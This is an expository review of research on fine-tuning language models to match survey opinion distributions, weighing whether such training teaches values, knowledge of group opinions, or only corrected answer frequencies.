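# Do Language Models Trained on Opinion Distributions Learn Values or Only Answer Frequencies?

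## How a model is trained to match an opinion distribution

A large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Opinion-distribution training is a form of fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task after the model's main training. The task is to reproduce the opinion distribution of a population or group, which is the share of its people who chose each answer to a survey question. If 54% of the people in a poll chose option A, the model should give A a probability of 0.54, and the same goes for the other options.

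Most of the interest comes from researchers who want cheap stand-ins for survey respondents. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) lists uses such as pre-testing a questionnaire before a large survey and simulating human behaviour in artificial societies. These uses only require accurate numbers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, aims more broadly for a model that matches the distribution of human values in general, in book reviews as well as in politics. For that aim, what the training changed matters a good deal. A company that trains an assistant on poll results, and the people who take the assistant's advice, need to know whether the advice has changed along with the poll answers. If only the answer frequencies changed, there is no basis for saying the assistant represents the public outside the questionnaire. But training on a group's answers could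 also carry that group's prejudices into work that nobody meant to alter, if it changed the assistant's broader tendencies.

Before researchers trained models to match opinion distributions, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) began the systematic study of how well existing models matched them. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. The study tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Every group's answers were closer to the general public's than any model's were. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Naming a group in the prompt made the models match that group only modestly better, so training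 was the obvious next thing to try.

### The training procedure

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on a large scale in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, and their method is a good example. The training part of their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, each with the answers of 22 US groups defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion. This gives about 70,000 question-group pairs. Another 133 questions, used only for evaluation, come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Suh and colleagues left out the polls behind OpinionQA so that they could test on it. They also dropped questions that had more than ten options or depended on an earlier question, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to tidy the wording of the rest.

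A training example starts with a group prompt, the text that names the population whose answers the model should give. In SubPOP, this is an earlier survey question with its answer filled in, such as a question about which part of the United States the respondent lives in, answered with "the South". An instruction to keep the previous answers in mind comes next, followed by the survey question itself. One such question is about how likely it is these days that a woman loses a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. The options run from "very likely" (A) to "very unlikely" (D), with E for a refusal, and the prompt ends with "Answer:".

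At that point the model computes its probabilities for the next token, and the method reads off only those for the option letters. These are the first-token probabilities. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, who trained models in the same way on 46 countries of the World Values Survey, write the step out. The model has a raw score $z_i$ for each of the $n$ option letters, and the probability of option $i$ is

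$$p_\theta(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The division by the sum makes the option probabilities add up to 1, whatever probability the model gave to tokens that are not option letters.

The target is what the group answered. Pew gives each respondent a weight that corrects for over- and under-represented kinds of people, so the share for option A is the total weight of the group members who chose A, divided by the total weight of all the members who answered. Call this share $p_H(a)$ for option $a$. The loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human shares to the model's probabilities:

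$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{a} p_H(a)\,\log\frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

Suh and colleagues average the forward KL divergence over all pairs of question and group. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. "Forward" means that the human distribution comes first, so the human shares weight the loss. The loss grows large when many people chose an answer and the model gives it little probability. To keep the loss low, the model has to give enough probability to every answer that a sizeable part of the group chose. Cao and colleagues describe this matching as calibration, meaning agreement between a model's answer probabilities and the frequencies observed among people.

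The update that follows is simple at the level of the option letters. The slope of the loss with respect to the score $z_i$ is the model's probability for option $i$ minus the human share. Where the model's probability is too high, a training step lowers the score, and where it is too low, the step raises it, in proportion to the error. To bring this about, Suh and colleagues leave the original weights alone and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. For a weight matrix $W$ the adapted model uses

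$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices whose product has rank at most $r$. They set $r$ to 8 and $\alpha$ to 32, and attach adapters to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between positions in the text. Taking $BA$ away restores the original model exactly.

The loss depends on the model's probabilities at one token position, and the model never writes a sentence during this procedure. The loss is also computed separately for each question, so it does not connect an answer about taxes with an answer about schools.

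### Wasserstein distance, and an example

KL divergence takes no notice of the order of the options, and survey options usually have one. Santurkar and colleagues give the case of a question to which everybody answers "a great deal". A model that puts everything on "a fair amount" is nearly right and a model that puts everything on "not at all" is badly wrong, but KL divergence rates the two alike. They therefore measure with Wasserstein distance: the least amount of probability, times the number of steps along the scale, that one must move to turn one distribution into the other. For options in order it reduces to a sum over cumulative shares. With $N$ options, and with $F_H(i)$ and $F_\theta(i)$ for the share of people and of model probability on options 1 to $i$, the distance is

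$$W = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left|F_H(i) - F_\theta(i)\right|$$

Dividing by $N-1$, the length of the scale, keeps the result between 0 (a perfect match) and 1. The calculation excludes refusals because they have no place on the scale. Suh and colleagues print the formula without the division, so readers comparing figures should check which version each one uses.

An OpinionQA question that Jo uses as an illustration has respondents say what priority they would give to more federal spending on education, for the sake of future generations. Set the human shares beside those of an invented model that leans too heavily on the favourite:

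| Answer | People | Invented model | People, cumulative | Model, cumulative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A top priority | 53.8% | 90% | 53.8% | 90% | 0.362 |
| B. Important, but not a top priority | 34.0% | 8% | 87.8% | 98% | 0.102 |
| C. A lower priority | 8.2% | 1% | 96.0% | 99% | 0.030 |
| D. Should not be done | 3.9% | 1% | 99.9% | 100% | (end of scale) |

The three gaps add up to 0.494, and a third of that is about 0.165. Correcting the model would therefore mean moving its probability by about half a step on average, on a scale three steps long. A model that gave each answer 25% would score 0.292, so the invented model is much closer to the public's distribution than an even spread is. Its top answer is also the public's top answer, so a method that compared only top answers would count it as fully correct on this question.

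The same model's KL loss is about 0.44. The next training step would lower the score of A, whose probability is 0.362 too high, and raise the score of B, whose probability is 0.26 too low. It would also raise the scores of C and D, but by less.

Suh and colleagues also tried Wasserstein distance as the training loss. The distance on validation questions was about the same as with KL. They kept KL because it doesn't require the options to be ordered.

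### Full distribution, favourite answer or individual answers

The crudest alternative to training on the full distribution is to train on only the most common answer. This turns the education shares into 100, 0, 0 and 0%, so training would push the invented model's 90% toward 100%, further from the public's answers. Suh and colleagues compared targets on Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. With a group prompt and no training, its average Wasserstein distance to human answers on OpinionQA was 0.173. Training on the most common answer reduced this only slightly, to 0.163, while training on the full distribution reduced it to 0.106. On the General Social Survey questions, the three figures were 0.206, 0.178 and 0.121.

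Suh and colleagues also tested an intermediate method that repeats each question 50 or 100 times, each time with a single answer, so that the answers occur in proportion to the human shares. With 100 copies the distances were 0.107 and 0.123, practically the same as for the full distribution. They argue that the full distribution does better by more than rounding can explain, and they put the rounding error at 0.01 for 50 copies and 0.005 for 100. But the largest gaps in their own figures are smaller than that, at 0.009 for 50 copies and 0.002 for 100. The good reason to prefer the full distribution is that it needs only one training example per question instead of 50 or 100.

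The two come out nearly equal, as the mathematics predicts. Suppose each training example is one person's answer to a prompt that names only the group, and the loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_\theta$ of the answer given. Averaged over many respondents, this becomes $-\sum_a p_H(a)\log p_\theta(a)$, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant that doesn't depend on the model, so the same $p_\theta$ minimizes both. A model trained only on single answers should therefore still end up with the group's shares, given enough of them.

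Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested how many training examples a model needs to match the variety of human answers. They measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question coincide, and divided the model's figure by the human one. For the education question the chance is 0.41 among people and 0.82 for the invented model, a ratio of about 2, so the model's answers are spread over half as many effective choices as the public's. They trained four instruction-tuned models of two to four billion parameters on individual answers to three large surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on very few examples could make the match worse. One model that began near the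 human level rose to a ratio of 2.22 on the General Social Survey before it recovered. A model can also match the variety of human answers without matching their distribution. If it gave 34.0% to A and 53.8% to B on the education question, its ratio would be 1, but it would favour B while the public favours A.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, reports an apparently opposite result. Ziaei also trained on individual answers, using 100,000 from twelve countries in the World Values Survey, with a description of about 60 words for each respondent. The most accurate of the resulting models, Tulu 3 70B, predicted 57.9% of answers correctly and kept half of the human spread, measured by standard deviation. For Nigeria it kept 11%. But Ziaei trained this model with direct preference optimisation instead of cross-entropy. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of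 one answer relative to another and has no term that rewards getting the shares right. Plain supervised training on a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, reduced the spread much less, from 0.73 of the human level to 0.68. The main figures also use only each model's most probable answer for each respondent, which would hide variety in the probabilities. This cannot fully explain the Tulu model's low spread, since drawing answers at random from its unaltered probabilities raised the spread only from 0.50 of the human level to 0.51.

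Cross-entropy over a set of options is lowest when the model predicts the full distribution of answers among people who fit the description. Jo relies on this property in calling it a proper scoring rule, a measure that is at its best only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. Ziaei says that cross-entropy leads a model to the average answer when the description does not determine what a person will say, but that is how squared error behaves.

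Another of Ziaei's experiments shows the effect of the objective most clearly. The Qwen model sampled answers, and each answer received a reward equal to its share among people from the same country. This reward favors the most common answer over a match to the distribution. On the education question, a model that always answered A would average 0.54, the invented model would average 0.51, and a model that matched the public exactly would average 0.41. The KL loss reverses this order. The exact match has a loss of zero, and the model that always answers A has an infinite loss because it gives no probability to other answers that people chose. After training on the reward, the Qwen model had 0.21 of the human spread.

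Some training on individual answers aims to predict what a particular person will say rather than to match a distribution. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-14B to predict one answer from a respondent's profile, and *Aplaud* (2026) predicts a person's answers to new questions from that person's earlier answers. Findings about these models, and about Ziaei's preference-trained models, should be applied to distribution-trained models only with caution.

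The results also depend on the starting model. Suh and colleagues mainly trained base models, which have learned only to continue text. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, given the same training, did almost as well on OpinionQA (0.109) but clearly worse on the General Social Survey (0.148, against 0.121 for the base model). The best results therefore come from base models, which few people use, since the assistants they consult are instruction-tuned.

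### Why a match does not show a value

A disposition is a stable tendency to judge, write and choose in a certain way across many situations. A value here means a disposition to favour some ends over others, which shows in many tasks and not only in survey answers. A person who values education will, other things equal, vote for the school budget, give to the library and argue for education in conversation, as well as tell a pollster that it matters.

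The training loss measures only that one sign. It is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares, regardless of how the model produces them. Two models with identical probabilities on the trained prompts have identical losses, even if one would favour schools when drafting a town budget and the other would not, so accuracy on the trained format cannot distinguish them. It is also unclear what value a perfect match would express. The 53.8% reflects disagreement among people who each gave one answer, and it could arise even if hardly any of them were ambivalent.

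Santurkar and colleagues use the phrase "LM opinions" for brevity and deny that models have opinions of their own. They leave open whether agreement on multiple-choice questions carries over to open-ended use. Even within surveys, the result depends on how the model's answer is measured. *Speak vs. Know* compares the option-letter probabilities, which determine what the model would answer, with the percentages the model gives when it has to state a distribution in words, and finds the stated percentages closer to the shape of human opinion. Because the position of an option can sway the result, *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) has the model reply in free text and uses a second model to sort the replies into the survey's categories. Training on first-token probabilities directly fits only the first of these three measures, the option-letter probabilities.

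There are three main views of what the training changes. The first is that it only corrects answer frequencies, which temperature scaling (flattening or sharpening all the probabilities by a single number) can partly do. The second is that it teaches the model what groups think without making the model hold those views, which would explain why SubPOP training also helps on new questions and groups. The third is that it shifts the model's own dispositions. Four tests can help distinguish these views: whether answers to different questions are consistent with each other, whether they stay the same across wordings and formats, whether the training also changes open-ended writing and advice, and whether the change persists through unrelated prompts and further training. Researchers have run few direct tests on distribution-trained models, and most of those use small open models.

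## The view that training only corrects answer frequencies

On the first view, an untrained model already ranks the answers in roughly the order that people do, and its only fault is that it gives its top answer too much probability or, less often, too little. Training corrects the probabilities, the view holds, but teaches the model nothing about schools, taxes or the public and doesn't change its behaviour outside the questionnaire. An election forecaster who names the right winner in most districts but gives every winner a 95% chance has a similar fault. Anyone could improve those forecasts by moving all the probabilities toward the middle, without knowing anything about the districts.

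Temperature makes the same repair to a language model. It divides every score by a number $T$ before the model turns scores into probabilities. This amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they add up to 1:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. At a temperature of 3, the invented model's 90, 8, 1 and 1% on the education-spending question become about 53, 24, 12 and 12%, and its distance from the public's answers falls from 0.165 to about 0.067. Changing only the temperature removes about 60% of the error, although the model has learned nothing about education. But choosing 3 required some knowledge of the public's answers, so a fair test has to choose the temperature on one set of questions and apply it to others.

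### How much of the gain one number gives

Jo compared training with adjusting the temperature on OpinionQA, using Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a very small instruction-tuned model from Meta. Jo trained the model on 70% of the questions, used 15% to select the best version and kept 15% for testing. As a simpler alternative to training, Jo used one temperature for all questions, chosen to minimize the average distance on the training questions. Jo also fitted a separate temperature to each question, using that question's true answers and allowing values up to 10.

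The untrained model's mean distance was 0.22. The global temperature reduced it to 0.17, and the question-by-question temperatures reduced it to 0.11. The trained model's mean distance was 0.12 on its training questions and 0.13 on the test questions. The global temperature, a single number, therefore accounts for about 0.05 of the trained model's 0.09 improvement on the test questions, or roughly half. This estimate is loose because the 0.22 and 0.17 are averages over the whole dataset while the 0.13 covers only the test questions, and because rounding alone would allow any share between 44% and 67%.

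Jo writes that the trained model beats temperature scaling. It does beat a single temperature applied to all questions, but not a temperature fitted separately to each question. Fitting each question requires the poll's results, so the method can't predict a poll, but it shows roughly how well flattening and sharpening can do on these questions. The trained model does nearly as well on questions whose answers it has never seen. A defender of the frequency view could say that training teaches the model how much to flatten its answers to each question. That would fit the results, but the model would need some information about how divided people are on each question to flatten its answers by the right amount, and that is already knowledge of public opinion.

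### Better than guessing?

Flattening can also improve a score when the model's ranking of the answers is worthless, because a confidently wrong model does better if it spreads its probability evenly. The frequency view requires a good ranking, so the right comparison is with a model that gives every option the same probability.

Suh and colleagues report this comparison for the base version of Llama-2-7B and for the chat version, which Meta trained further with human feedback. They also estimate a floor by drawing a new sample from each group's respondents and measuring how far the new sample's answers are from the original ones.

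| Average distance to human answers | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, group prompt only | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Base model, trained | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat model, group prompt only | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Chat model, trained | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| New sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The chat model's results support the frequency view. Before training, it did far worse than uniform guessing on OpinionQA, which Suh and colleagues attribute to its tendency to concentrate probability on a particular letter, such as "A". Training reduced its distance from the human answer distribution by 0.199. Replacing its original answers with equal probabilities for every option would have reduced the distance by 0.130, about two-thirds as much. On the General Social Survey, the proportion is about three-quarters.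 This overconfidence is a fault in how the model answers multiple-choice questions, and correcting it requires no knowledge of people's opinions.

This account explains the base model less well. Its distance before training was 0.173, about the same as for uniform guessing, so flattening its answers completely would have made it slightly worse. Training still reduced the distance by 0.067. A milder temperature adjustment might have achieved part of that reduction, but the base model was not greatly overconfident before training.

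Overconfidence alone doesn't explain all the differences between the base and chat models. If human feedback had only made the chat model overconfident, correcting that should have made it perform as well as the base model on every survey. After training, the two are nearly level on OpinionQA, whose questions come from the same polling organisation as the training data, but the chat model is clearly behind on the General Social Survey. It may already have lost some information about public opinion, or its overconfidence may have partly returned on a less familiar style of question, and the averages fit either explanation.

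The global temperature brought Jo's model to 0.17, hardly better than the 0.178 for uniform guessing in Suh and colleagues' data. The comparison is rough, since Suh and colleagues used about 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, while Jo used some 1,500 questions and the public as a whole. Uniform guessing can also do much worse on a single question, such as the one on education spending, where it scored 0.292. Still, the gain from the global temperature may mostly show that the untrained model was too sure of its answers, and very little about whether it ranked them correctly.

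### Correcting the answers and leaving the model alone

If training only improves answer frequencies, it should be possible to get much of the benefit without training the model. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* with post-hoc calibration, which corrects a model's answers after it has given them. They put 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and a global survey on science and health to 15 models. They obtained each model's answer distribution in three ways: by asking it for percentages, by sampling a single answer five times, and by asking for a single answer to each of five paraphrases of the question.

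The correction is a regression that predicts the human share for an option from the model's share. In one example, a question about trust in doctors and nurses, the model's shares are 60, 20, 20 and 0% and the human shares are 25, 50, 10 and 15%. This provides four training pairs, in which 60 should become 25, 20 should become 50, and so on. The regression was fitted on 80% of the questions and used to convert the model's shares on new questions, and the results were rescaled to add up to 100%. Its only input is the model's share, so the wording of the question and its options cannot affect the correction.

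Kambhatla and colleagues measure the match by an alignment score, which is 100% minus the normalised Wasserstein distance. The correction raised the score by 16.3 points on average, and it helped in 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model, prompt and way of asking. For their five main models without a group prompt, the average score rose from 64.0 to 84.6 for sampled answers and from 80.1 to 85.1 for written percentages. One to ten example distributions were usually enough to fit the regression. A regression fitted on two surveys still helped on the third in 85.5 to 92.8% of cases, depending on the survey.

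A correction that ignores what the questions are about brings a model's answers much closer to survey answers without changing the model's weights. It needs only a handful of examples and works on surveys it was not fitted to. This is the best evidence for the frequency view, because it shows that a closer match to survey answers is not, by itself, evidence that a model's values have changed.

But the detailed results raise the same doubt as Jo's. On the World Values Survey without a group prompt, nine of the fifteen corrected scores for the main models are exactly 80.3. They belong to four models, whose scores before correction ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. For three of the models, the corrected scores for high-, middle- and low-income respondents also match to the decimal. The regression had most likely become a flat line, which returns the same value whatever the model answered. After rescaling,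 a flat line gives every option an equal share, so in these cases the correction probably replaced the model's answers with a uniform distribution, which happened to be closer to the real one.

The OpinionQA results support the view better. Corrected scores for sampled answers are around 89, compared with 82 for uniform guessing in Suh and colleagues' results. The two sets of results are based on different selections of questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models' own ranking of the answers carried real information.

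A single correction also suits some groups better than others. With written percentages and no group prompt, the average score for Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1, while the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6.

### How varied the answers are

The frequency view makes a prediction about variety. Training should flatten the answers of a model that is too sure and sharpen those of a model that is too unsure, until both are as varied as people's answers. Skobelev and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. In symbols, with $p$ for the human distribution and $q$ for the model's, the chance that two answers coincide (the collision probability $C$) and the ratio $R$ between model and people are:

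$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

Skobelev and colleagues prove that the KL divergence limits the difference between the two collision probabilities:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Whether two answers match depends only on the pair, so the human and model chances of a match can't differ by more than the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs. (Total variation distance is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.) By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. The KL divergence for a pair of independent answers is twice that for a single answer, so the limit is the square root of the single-answer KL divergence. For the invented model on the education question, the difference in collision probability is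 0.40 and the limit is 0.66.

Opinion-distribution training reduces the KL divergence between the model's answers and people's answers, so if it succeeds, the variety of the model's answers must also approach the human level, without any other mechanism. Other objectives don't guarantee this. Preference training, for example, removed much of the variety from the answers of Ziaei's models.

Skobelev and colleagues' experiments on the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey support the prediction. About 3,000 individual answers were enough to bring all four models close to human variety. Spread evenly over the 376 General Social Survey questions, that would be about eight answers per question, far too few to determine what each demographic group thinks about each one. The models seem to have learned the right amount of variety well before they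 could have learned each group's views.

Training can also correct both too little variety and too much. When Skobelev and colleagues had the same models write computer programs, the two from Google wrote programs that were more alike than human programmers' solutions, and the two from Alibaba wrote programs that were less alike. Training on human solutions moved all four models toward the human level of variety.

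Their survey results also contain evidence that training does more than correct how varied a model's answers are. Before training, Qwen3.5-2B had median ratios between 0.99 and 1.10, so the typical variety of its answers was already about right. Training still moved its answers closer to the human distributions on all three surveys. A single temperature could explain very little of this improvement. Separate temperatures for each question might explain some of it, because a median can hide questions where the answers were too varied and others where they were not varied enough.

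Across all four models, the median total variation distance fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. It fell almost steadily with more training examples, so the fit seems to have kept improving after the variety reached the human level. Skobelev and colleagues found that the variety also held up against respondents whose answers they had kept out of training. Because this test used new people, it provides little evidence about new questions.

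### Calibration as a general skill

A broader version of the frequency view, which doesn't depend on temperature, is that models may learn a general skill of matching their probabilities to a target, and that survey data are just one way to teach it. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models without any opinion data. For each prompt, the models had to produce one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. One version of the training used the same forward KL divergence loss as opinion-distribution training, applied at each token of the number. The other trained the models on individual numbers drawn from the distribution. Both used LoRA adapters.

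The models then had to sample from 12 kinds of distribution absent from the training data. Both versions of the training typically cut the error, measured by Wasserstein distance, to between a quarter and a half of its earlier value. Even when Baldelli and colleagues picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, only the smallest of the 12 untrained models did better than its trained versions.

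Some of the skill carried over to ordinary language. Baldelli and colleagues prompted models 100 times each for answers such as a random city or animal. For Qwen3-14B, training on full distributions raised the share of distinct answers from 10.9% to 49.1%. Eight of the 12 models improved significantly under both versions of the training. The share fell for Qwen3-0.6B and both Llama models. Jo used one of those Llama models, so it would be risky to assume that the same skill explains Jo's results. The training also made most models worse at arithmetic, but in nearly every case they still predicted ordinary text about as well as before, which suggests that the training had not simply flattened all their probabilities.

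This supports the frequency view by showing that a model can get better at matching distributions without learning anything about people. But the prompts named the distribution. A survey question doesn't come with its results, so even a model that can match any target perfectly still has to work out what the target is. Baldelli and colleagues also didn't test their models on opinion questions. Doing so would be easy and informative, because any improvement on OpinionQA from training on numbers could not have come from learning about opinions. Researchers could then subtract it from the improvement that survey training produces.

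### What flattening can't explain

Jo points out that temperature never changes the order of the answers. If a model ranks "a lower priority" first and the public ranks it last, temperature can at best move all the options toward equal shares. This is why Jo had to cap the question-by-question temperatures.

Adjusting the temperature does not fully correct the model's answer frequencies even when the options are in the right order, because it shrinks all the gaps between their log probabilities by the same factor. On the education question, the invented model gives A about 11 times the probability of B, while people choose A about 1.6 times as often. Matching that ratio takes a temperature of 5.3. The ratio of B to C is 8 in the model and about 4 among people, so matching it takes a temperature of 1.5. C and D are tied in the model and would stay tied at any temperature, though twice as many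 people choose C as D. The best compromise, a temperature of a little over 2, leaves a distance of 0.057, about a third of the original error, and removing the rest requires information about this particular question.

Average distances do not show how much of a model's error is of this kind. For example, a model that swaps the public's shares of A and B has a distance of 0.066, almost the same as the invented model's at a temperature of 3, but no temperature would improve it. It would help if researchers also reported how often the untrained model ranks the answers in the same order as people do.

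There is some direct evidence that training changes the order of a model's answers. Jo gave the trained model MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge in multiple-choice form. On almost all of the 15 randomly selected topics that Jo shows, the model had become less certain and also less accurate. Flattening explains the lower certainty. It can't explain the lower accuracy, because the top answer stays on top at any temperature. Jo suspects that training on option letters confused the model about option letters elsewhere. If so, the training did something beyond correcting frequencies, but this was damage and had nothing to do with opinions. (In free-form replies, Jo noticed no difference.)

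A correction with one or two adjustable numbers, such as a single temperature or a regression like Kambhatla and colleagues', needs very few examples and then stops improving. When Suh and colleagues trained three models on random portions of their data, the models kept improving long after such a correction would have levelled off. A quarter of the data, roughly 17,000 question-group pairs, gave 72 to 78% of the full improvement, and the distance kept falling as they added the rest. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce the distance for Mistral-7B, another small open model, from 0.096 to 0.07 on OpinionQA.

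Jo's results across topics are more ambiguous. Jo trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or politics, and tested it on seven others. Nearly every combination improved, as one would expect from a correction that doesn't depend on the topic. The gains were uneven, and the three largest were from COVID-19 to trust in institutions, from politics to trust in institutions, and from technology companies to the culture around technology. Jo takes this as a sign that training carries over between related topics. But two of the three have trust as the target, so the untrained model may have had the most room for improvement there. Subtracting the gain from a global temperature on each topic would help distinguish these explanations.

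The results on group prompts are the strongest evidence against the frequency view. Suh and colleagues tested whether naming a group in the prompt moved the model's answers toward that group in particular. Before training on opinion distributions, Llama-2-7B's answers showed no sensible pattern when the prompt named different levels of education. After training, its answers for a named level were closest to those of people with that level or a similar one, even for levels missing from the training data. Applying the same temperature to every prompt could not have produced this result, because it can't make the answers differ between groups in the right direction.

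## The view that the model learns what groups think without holding it

The second view accepts that training teaches the model something about people, but holds that the model only gets better at predicting how a given group is likely to answer a given question. A good pollster has the same skill. She can estimate how Protestants and atheists will each answer a question about prayer in schools without drawing on her own opinion of it.

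Predicting an opinion differs from holding it because different evidence should change each. In the education-spending poll, 53.8% of people called more spending a top priority. If the next poll finds 40%, a predictor that still gives 54% needs correcting. A person who thinks education should come first may have no reason to change her mind after reading the same poll. Her opinion also affects what she recommends and does when nobody has asked her what the public thinks, which a prediction need not do.

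### Why the group prompt favours this view

SubPOP pairs its training questions with 22 groups, so the same model is trained to answer as a liberal in one example and as a conservative in another, with only the group prompt changed. A model that had one opinion and expressed it regardless of the prompt would fit at least one of the groups badly.

The loss shows how badly. Suppose two groups answer a question with distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a model ignores the group prompt and gives both the same distribution. Its average loss is lowest when that distribution is the midpoint $m = (p_1 + p_2)/2$, and the loss that remains is

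$$\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_2 \,\|\, m)$$

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. It equals what the model can gain on the question by using the group prompt. If 80% of liberals and 20% of conservatives answer yes, the gain is 0.19. If 55% of liberals and 50% of conservatives do, it is about 0.001. So the training rewards knowledge of groups mainly on divisive questions. On other questions, a model can do nearly as well by learning what people in general answer.

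None of this requires the model to treat the answers as other people's. A SubPOP prompt presents a respondent who has just answered that they live in the South, and the model continues as that respondent rather than reporting what Southerners think. Cao and colleagues mix the two forms. They ask how someone from a given country would answer, then supply the start of a first-person reply. This is closer to acting than to polling, but an actor who plays a liberal one night and a conservative the next need not agree with either. The training targets also don't fit a single character well, because they describe the disagreement within a whole group.

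The argument would be weaker if each group had its own weights, as in Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that Suh and colleagues used for comparison. It fine-tunes six models on text from different communities, has each write an answer, and uses another model to pick the one that best suits the group in question. One could plausibly say that each of the six holds its community's outlook. The system predicted groups' most common answers on OpinionQA better than plain prompting did, with an error rate of 55.6% rather than 72.7%. But it matched answer distributions poorly, with an average distance of 0.285, far worse than uniform guessing.

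### New questions and new groups

A model that had only memorised its training answers would do no better on new questions. Suh and colleagues tested four base models on surveys outside the training data: two sizes of Llama-2, Mistral-7B and the much larger Llama-3-70B. They report that, compared with the best method that needed no training, training reduced the distance to human answers by 32 to 46% on OpinionQA and by 39 to 42% on the General Social Survey. The OpinionQA distances fell from between 0.138 and 0.173 to between 0.094 and 0.106, a reduction of 32 to 40%, so the reported 46% looks too high. The low end for the General Social Survey should be 34%, because the untrained Mistral-7B did better with a longer prompt than with the group prompt alone.

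That longer prompt gave the model the group's real answer distributions on the five most similar training questions, which are the kind of facts that training is meant to teach. On OpinionQA, all four models did worse with it than with the plain group prompt. Suh and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was the structured format in which the models had to reply. Still, giving a model the relevant facts was evidently not enough for it to use them well, and training helped far more.

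The gains varied considerably by topic, as one would expect if they depend on knowledge. On the poll about trust in science, Llama-2-7B's distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053. On the poll about guns, which were not the main topic of any training poll, it fell only from 0.191 to 0.145. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B show the same contrast. Some gun questions may be hard for a different reason. In one, respondents say why they own a gun, but a group prompt such as "the South" doesn't specify whether they own one.

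For each group, Suh and colleagues measure how much training closes the gap between the untrained model's distance and the floor, which is the distance for a new sample of the same respondents. For people aged 18 to 29, the distance fell from 0.185 to 0.096 against a floor of 0.023, so training closed 55% of the gap. The average was 43% across the 23 groups left out of the training data and 47% across the 22 groups in it. The gains were smallest for people whose race Pew records as "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%). Suh and colleagues ran this test only on Llama-2-7B.

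The age groups are the most informative, because no training prompt mentioned anyone's age. If the trained model better predicts what young people in particular think, it probably learned their opinions from the text of its original training, and the survey data taught it to turn that knowledge into probabilities over option letters. The second view would then be a more modest claim, that training mostly teaches the model to use knowledge it already had.

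But a closer match to young people's answers is not by itself evidence that the model has learned what young people think. A model that moved toward the American public in general would also move toward most of the groups within it.

### How much the group's name matters

Suh and colleagues' steering test was designed to separate these two explanations. They name one group in the prompt, $g_s$, and measure how far the model's predictions are from the real answers of another, $g_t$:

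$$W\big(p_H(\cdot \mid q, g_t),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, g_s)\big)$$

They average this over the questions $q$ and compare it with the distance between the two groups' real answers. If the model uses the group's name, naming the wrong group should make the predictions worse, and more so when the two groups are far apart. The education results fit this prediction, but they might only reflect interpolation between the two levels in the training data. Interpolation can't explain the results for age, where every group was new and the pattern still resembled the human one. The patterns for party and ideology also resembled the human ones. For race, the "other" category was an exception, which Suh and colleagues attribute to how mixed that group is. The untrained model showed no comparable pattern on any of these traits.

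The test rules out the possibility that the trained model gives the same answers whichever group the prompt names. It doesn't establish that the error grows in proportion to the distance between groups, because Suh and colleagues present the results as heat maps and give no figure for how well the two patterns agree. It also doesn't show how much of the overall gain depends on the group's name.

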